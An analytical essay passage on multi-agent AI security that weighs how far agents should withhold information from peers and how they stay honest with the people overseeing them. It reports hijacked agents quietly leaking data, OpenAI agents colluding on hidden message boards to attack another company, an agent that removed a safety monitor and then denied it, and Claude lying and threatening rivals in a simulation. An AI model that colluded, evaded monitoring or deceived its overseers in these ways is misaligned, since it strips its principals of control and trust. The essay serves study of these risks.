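The ledger agent couldn't use AcMAS itself, because it sees its peers' messages but not the activity behind them. The company would have to run the detector and pass on the result. The method also needs examples of normal work from sound agents. If an agent was misaligned from the start, the detector might treat its misaligned behaviour as normal.

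### A peer that answers correctly and collects information

A hijacked mail agent could report every invoice accurately and still copy everything it learns to the attacker. It would do well under most of the methods above. Recipients would score its answers highly, the DecentLLMs evaluators would find no fault with them, and a classifier that predicts correct answers would favour it. None of these experiments reports results for an agent that does its job correctly while secretly collecting information, and there appears to be no direct evidence on whether peers can recognise one.

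Of Xie and colleagues' four behaviours, execution delay is the closest to collecting information, because it leaves answers mostly correct. AgentXposed missed between 36 and 44% of the agents that delayed execution. Delaying agents still left a visible trace, because they increased the amount of text processed by 68% in peer-to-peer teams on one multiple-choice test. An agent that collects information may need to ask only one extra question, so it would probably be harder to detect.

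Xie and colleagues also found that subtle attackers did less damage to the team's results. This is reassuring if wrong answers are the only concern, but it doesn't apply to leaks, because a peer can steal every supplier's bank details without making any answer worse.

*PropGuard* (2026) shows what current detectors look for. Under its instructions, an agent is compromised if, for example, it manipulates other agents' answers, adopts a position from a compromised neighbour or blindly follows corrupted tool output. The detector also compares the agent's memory with its task to find injected content. This check could catch the mail agent, because the hidden instructions from the email may still be in its memory. The detector would miss a misaligned agent that has a clean memory and reasons independently.

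The test of compositional leaks by Patil and colleagues is more relevant, because its attackers tried to extract information rather than cause wrong answers. Agents that considered the questioner's motives stopped most attacks, but the researchers measured whether agents blocked a leak, not whether they correctly identified a bad peer.

If the other agents share only what a task requires, the mail agent has to ask for any other information it wants to collect, and each request leaves evidence in the company's logs. If they post everything in a shared channel, it can simply read the messages and do nothing unusual until it sends the data out. So although openness helps agents catch a peer that gives them conflicting accounts, it can make a peer that only reads harder to detect.

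The ledger agent can also judge the request instead of the peer, as need-to-know requires. This wouldn't expose a hijacked payment agent, though, because the payment agent has a good reason to ask for bank details and would ask the same way whether or not it was compromised.

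## Whether guardedness weakens honesty or human oversight

Since the ledger agent can't reliably tell which other agents are compromised, a cautious company might have it limit what it tells all of them. An agent that gets used to deciding what other agents may know could start deciding what the finance team may know too. And if agents routinely withhold information from one another, a person who reads their messages can't easily tell whether they are being careful or hiding something.

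The philosopher Sissela Bok raised a similar concern about people in *Secrets* (1982). She argued that secrecy tends to spread, because people who discover how much control it gives them want more of it, and others become secretive to imitate them or protect themselves. She thought secrecy was hardest to justify when the people keeping the secrets have power over others and answer to nobody.

Hammond et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, name collusion as one of three main ways in which groups of agents fail. They also list information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others don't, among seven factors that raise the risk. A need-to-know rule deliberately creates such asymmetries. But it could also make collusion harder, because agents need to communicate to collude.

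### Open with peers and closed to people

In 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a hard cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Together they attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

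Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in late August that there was no evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the others. This is possibly because an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to object may never have seen it. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. The apparent lack of objections is therefore weak evidence about what an ordinary agent would do in a monitored workplace. Some agents in the DeepMind experiment did object to cheating.

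Fortune (2026), citing independent researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents also used a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Anyone could have read the wiki, and it worked as a private channel only because nobody was looking. Oversight therefore takes more than putting agents' messages where people can see them. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers later traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of this is unconfirmed.

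Anderson draws several lessons from these and similar incidents. A group may lack a safety property that each of its members has, so agents that would each accept correction on their own may resist it as a group. When one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies in the same situation are likely to go wrong too. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent helped make them defer to other agents, which suggests that too much cooperation can also be a fault.

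In these incidents the agents told one another a great deal but, as far as anyone knows, told people nothing. Supporters of restriction broadly want agents to be open with people and more guarded with one another. The incidents are a strong argument for openness towards people, but they are not evidence that guardedness between agents caused the problem.

### Different duties to peers and principals

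Supporters of restriction can answer the worry by saying that an agent should be guarded with peers, be fully open with its principals, and never deceive either. People in many jobs do something similar. A bank clerk who won't discuss a customer's account with a curious colleague is still expected to answer an auditor's questions about it, and few people would see a contradiction.

The rule helps oversight only if the agent also tells its principals what it has withheld. Suppose the ledger agent sends the mail agent a list of unpaid invoices and leaves this note for the finance team: "The mail agent asked for full context. I withheld the supplier's bank account because the query did not require it." The team can then check whether withholding the account was sensible. The note also shows that the mail agent asked for more than it needed, which may be the first sign of the hijacking.

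A workable standard for full openness is that the agent answers any question from the finance team truthfully and volunteers whatever they would want to know. If it sent them everything, they would stop reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, similarly calls for models to be forthright with users about their actions, especially anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential.

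The rule is harder to apply to the coordinator, which the other agents treat as a principal but which an attacker can also hijack. If the ledger agent were fully open with the coordinator, a hijacked coordinator could get the complete file by asking for it. The ledger agent should therefore tell the coordinator only what the coordinator's job requires and be fully open only with people, whom it can reach by a route that the coordinator doesn't control.

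### Five answers to one request

Whether a guarded agent is also honest depends on how it withholds information. In *Lying* (1978), Bok defined a lie as a statement meant to deceive. Misleading is broader, since a person can deceive with true statements, gestures or silence. Bok held that every lie needs a justification, but not every secret does.

Suppose the mail agent asks for all unpaid invoices from one supplier. There are nine, and three of them concern the delivery in question. The ledger agent could give any of five answers:

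| Answer | What the ledger agent does | Type | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Sends all nine invoices | Nothing withheld | Yes |
| Partial, marked as partial | Sends three and says that it is leaving others out | Withholding | Yes |
| Open refusal | Says that it can't share the invoices | Withholding | Yes |
| Partial, passed off as complete | Sends three as if they were the full list | Misleading | No |
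| False answer | Says that there are only three | Lying | No |

Full disclosure is honest, but it can be wrong because the company also owes its suppliers some discretion. The marked partial answer and the open refusal withhold information from the mail agent without giving it a false belief. The agent knows that there is more to ask for and can take the matter to the finance team.

When the ledger agent passes off three invoices as the full list, its answer is dishonest even if every figure it sends is correct, because it is trying to make the mail agent believe that no others exist. A refusal can be dishonest for the same reason if it comes with a false excuse, such as a claim that the database is down.

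A partial answer is harder to classify as honest or deceptive when it isn't labeled as partial. If the mail agent asks for all the invoices, it will naturally assume that whatever it receives is all of them. But it has no reason to assume this if every agent knows that its peers send only what a task requires. The company could therefore post a standing notice that answers between agents may be incomplete. Because the notice applies to every agent, it also wouldn't alert a compromised agent that it is under suspicion.

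The ledger agent seldom knows whether a peer is working for a thief. Some people would defend lying to one that is, and a false bank account might even help trap the attacker. But in the earlier example of a check on 1,000 peers, most of the flagged peers were sound. An agent that lied to every flagged peer would mostly be deceiving honest colleagues, who would then put the false figures in their work for the finance team. If the company wants decoy records, people should create them and keep track of which ones are false.

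### OpenAI's rules on secrets and lies

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec addresses this conflict by stating that models must not reveal privileged information without permission, including private content from users and developers. If nobody has marked whether information is private, the model should lean towards treating it as confidential. Before sending privileged information to an outside party, the model should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the user's request covers the disclosure. As with contextual integrity, whether the model should share information depends on the recipient.

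By default, models must also not mislead users, developers or third parties. OpenAI counts two things as lying: an intentionally untrue statement (a lie of commission), and deliberately withholding information that would materially change someone's understanding of the truth (a lie of omission). A peer would presumably count as a third party, so an unlabelled partial answer could break the rule. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

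1. a good answer
2. a refusal
3. a lie of omission
4. a lie of commission
5. revealing confidential information

An open refusal is better than either kind of lie, which fits the rule of being guarded but never false. The bottom of the ranking conflicts with that rule, because a model should lie if the only alternative is to reveal a secret. OpenAI treats this as a last resort and never allows a lie to protect instructions that are only assumed to be confidential. In its example, a strictly confidential instruction bans the word "delve". If a user keeps probing for the instruction and demands a yes or no on whether the model has seen it, the model may answer "no".

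OpenAI's reason is that a refusal can reveal information. Suppose a supplier's account number has eight digits, which allows 100 million possibilities, and the ledger agent denies false guesses but refuses to comment on true ones. If the mail agent asks whether the number is below 50 million, it can take a refusal as a yes. Each question like this halves the remaining possibilities, so 27 questions are enough to find the number (2^27 is about 134 million).

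The ledger agent can avoid this without lying if it refuses every question about account numbers, whether the guess is right or wrong. OpenAI's model does the same when the user first asks whether its instructions mention "delve". The method is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because a user can hide a probe in a question that looks innocent, and a chatbot that refused all such questions would be useless. An agent with a narrow job has fewer subjects to protect, so a company could probably forbid its ledger agent to lie at all and lose very little.

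The 2025 rules also leave gaps in honesty and openness towards principals. Developers can override the default ban on lying with explicit instructions. In one example, a developer tells a chatbot to hide from users which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves of the chatbot replying that it isn't sure. OpenAI also keeps some models' step-by-step reasoning from both users and developers, except perhaps in summary, partly for competitive reasons. A company that wants to know why its ledger agent withheld something may therefore have to rely on the agent's own explanation.

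OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks models to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

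Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. But he welcomed a new section that requires models to support oversight and correction, make their actions easy to follow, and flag any evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight. He also noted a new rule against getting around a prohibition by delegating the work. Under that rule, the ledger agent couldn't ask the matching agent to send a file it wasn't allowed to send itself.

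OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" these aims. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Messages and logs that travel further

Peers and principals are also harder to keep apart than the rule assumes, because agents pass messages on. If the ledger agent sends three invoices and says that it is leaving others out, the mail agent may tell the finance team only that there are three. Neither agent would have lied, but the finance team would think the company owes less than it does. If each retelling has a 10% chance of dropping the warning that invoices are missing, about 27% of such warnings will be lost after three retellings.

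The company can reduce this problem by attaching the note to the data as a label that software carries along, or by having the finance team get important figures directly from the ledger agent. The risk is another reason not to lie to peers, since a lie meant only for the mail agent can end up in a report to the finance team.

The records that people need for oversight are also valuable to attackers, and in the AgentLeak tests, logs often contained unnecessary private data. If the ledger agent logs an explanation of every decision for the finance team and quotes the bank details it withheld, an attacker who reaches the log gets everything the agent protected. Other agents should not be able to read the log, and the ledger agent can leave the bank details out of it. An entry such as "Withheld bank account, supplier 214" is enough for a person who can look the account up elsewhere.

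Choosing how long to keep the log is harder. Deleting it every month limits what an attacker can find, but a hijacked agent that asks for one harmless fact a week will stand out only in a longer record. A log with references instead of the details is safer to keep, although it would still reveal who asked for what.

### Telling people about a suspicion

Suppose the ledger agent begins to suspect the mail agent. A warning in the shared channel would also alert the mail agent. A private report to the finance team would avoid that, but it would leave the other agents unprotected until somebody acts. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread further when honest agents kept quiet.

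The ledger agent might be able to warn its peers without naming the suspect. For example, it could ask the payment agent to check the bank details on every invoice that day. A clever attacker may guess why, but the request would also make sense if there were no suspect.

Suppose the ledger agent has reported the mail agent, and the mail agent asks whether it has. Answering "no" would be a lie, and answering "yes" would reveal the report. Refusing to answer would also reveal it, unless the ledger agent always refuses such questions. The ledger agent should therefore decline to discuss its reports with peers from the start, before it has made any.

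OpenAI's 2025 rules require a model that has broken its own instructions to stop immediately and tell a human. They also forbid models to make whistleblowing a goal. Telling the finance team about the mail agent seems compatible with both rules, because the report stays with the people the agent works for. Writing to the police or the supplier without permission would be much closer to what OpenAI wants to prevent.

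A private report is useful only if someone reads it, and nobody read the complaints in the DeepMind study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* recommends continuous monitoring and ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures. False alarms are less of a problem for reporting than for cutting agents off, because a mistaken report takes the finance team some time to read, whereas isolating a sound agent stops its work.

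Companies should also question their agents, because most of the AE Studio agents that revealed a secret admitted it only when the user asked. The finance team could, for example, ask each agent every day whether anyone had requested something unusual and what the agent had withheld. This would work less well on a misaligned agent, which might lie, as the OpenAI agent did about the safety monitor.

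People can fail to pass on reports too. Thomas Larsen, who helped write the report on the German wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the incident immediately. In September the company released six more incident reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

### Whether discretion spreads to principals

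None of the disclosure experiments described so far trained agents to be discreet with peers and then measured how open they were with their principals. They therefore provide no direct evidence for or against the central worry that guardedness with peers will carry over to principals. In the AE Studio experiment, agents failed to volunteer what they had done, but nobody had trained them in discretion for the test, so the result can't show that discretion was the cause.

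A change in Anthropic's training provides slightly more relevant evidence. According to Anderson, the company had trained Claude to do business tasks and to resist adversarial agents. In a business simulation, Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that teaching an agent to protect itself from others can have unwanted effects. But Anthropic removed both kinds of training, so the result doesn't show which was responsible. Claude's victims were also rivals and customers, not its principals.

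Research on concealment from users gives more reason for concern. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions. This didn't happen when the training examples contained similar code but the user had asked for flawed examples for a class. The reason for a behaviour seems to affect how far it spreads, so training an agent to withhold things from peers may be safer if the examples make clear whom it is protecting and show it telling its principals afterwards.

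A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same office tasks and teaching only one of them to withhold information from peers. Both copies would then make mistakes that their principals would want to know about. If the guarded copy volunteered fewer of its mistakes, or denied more of them when asked, its guardedness toward peers would have extended to its principals.
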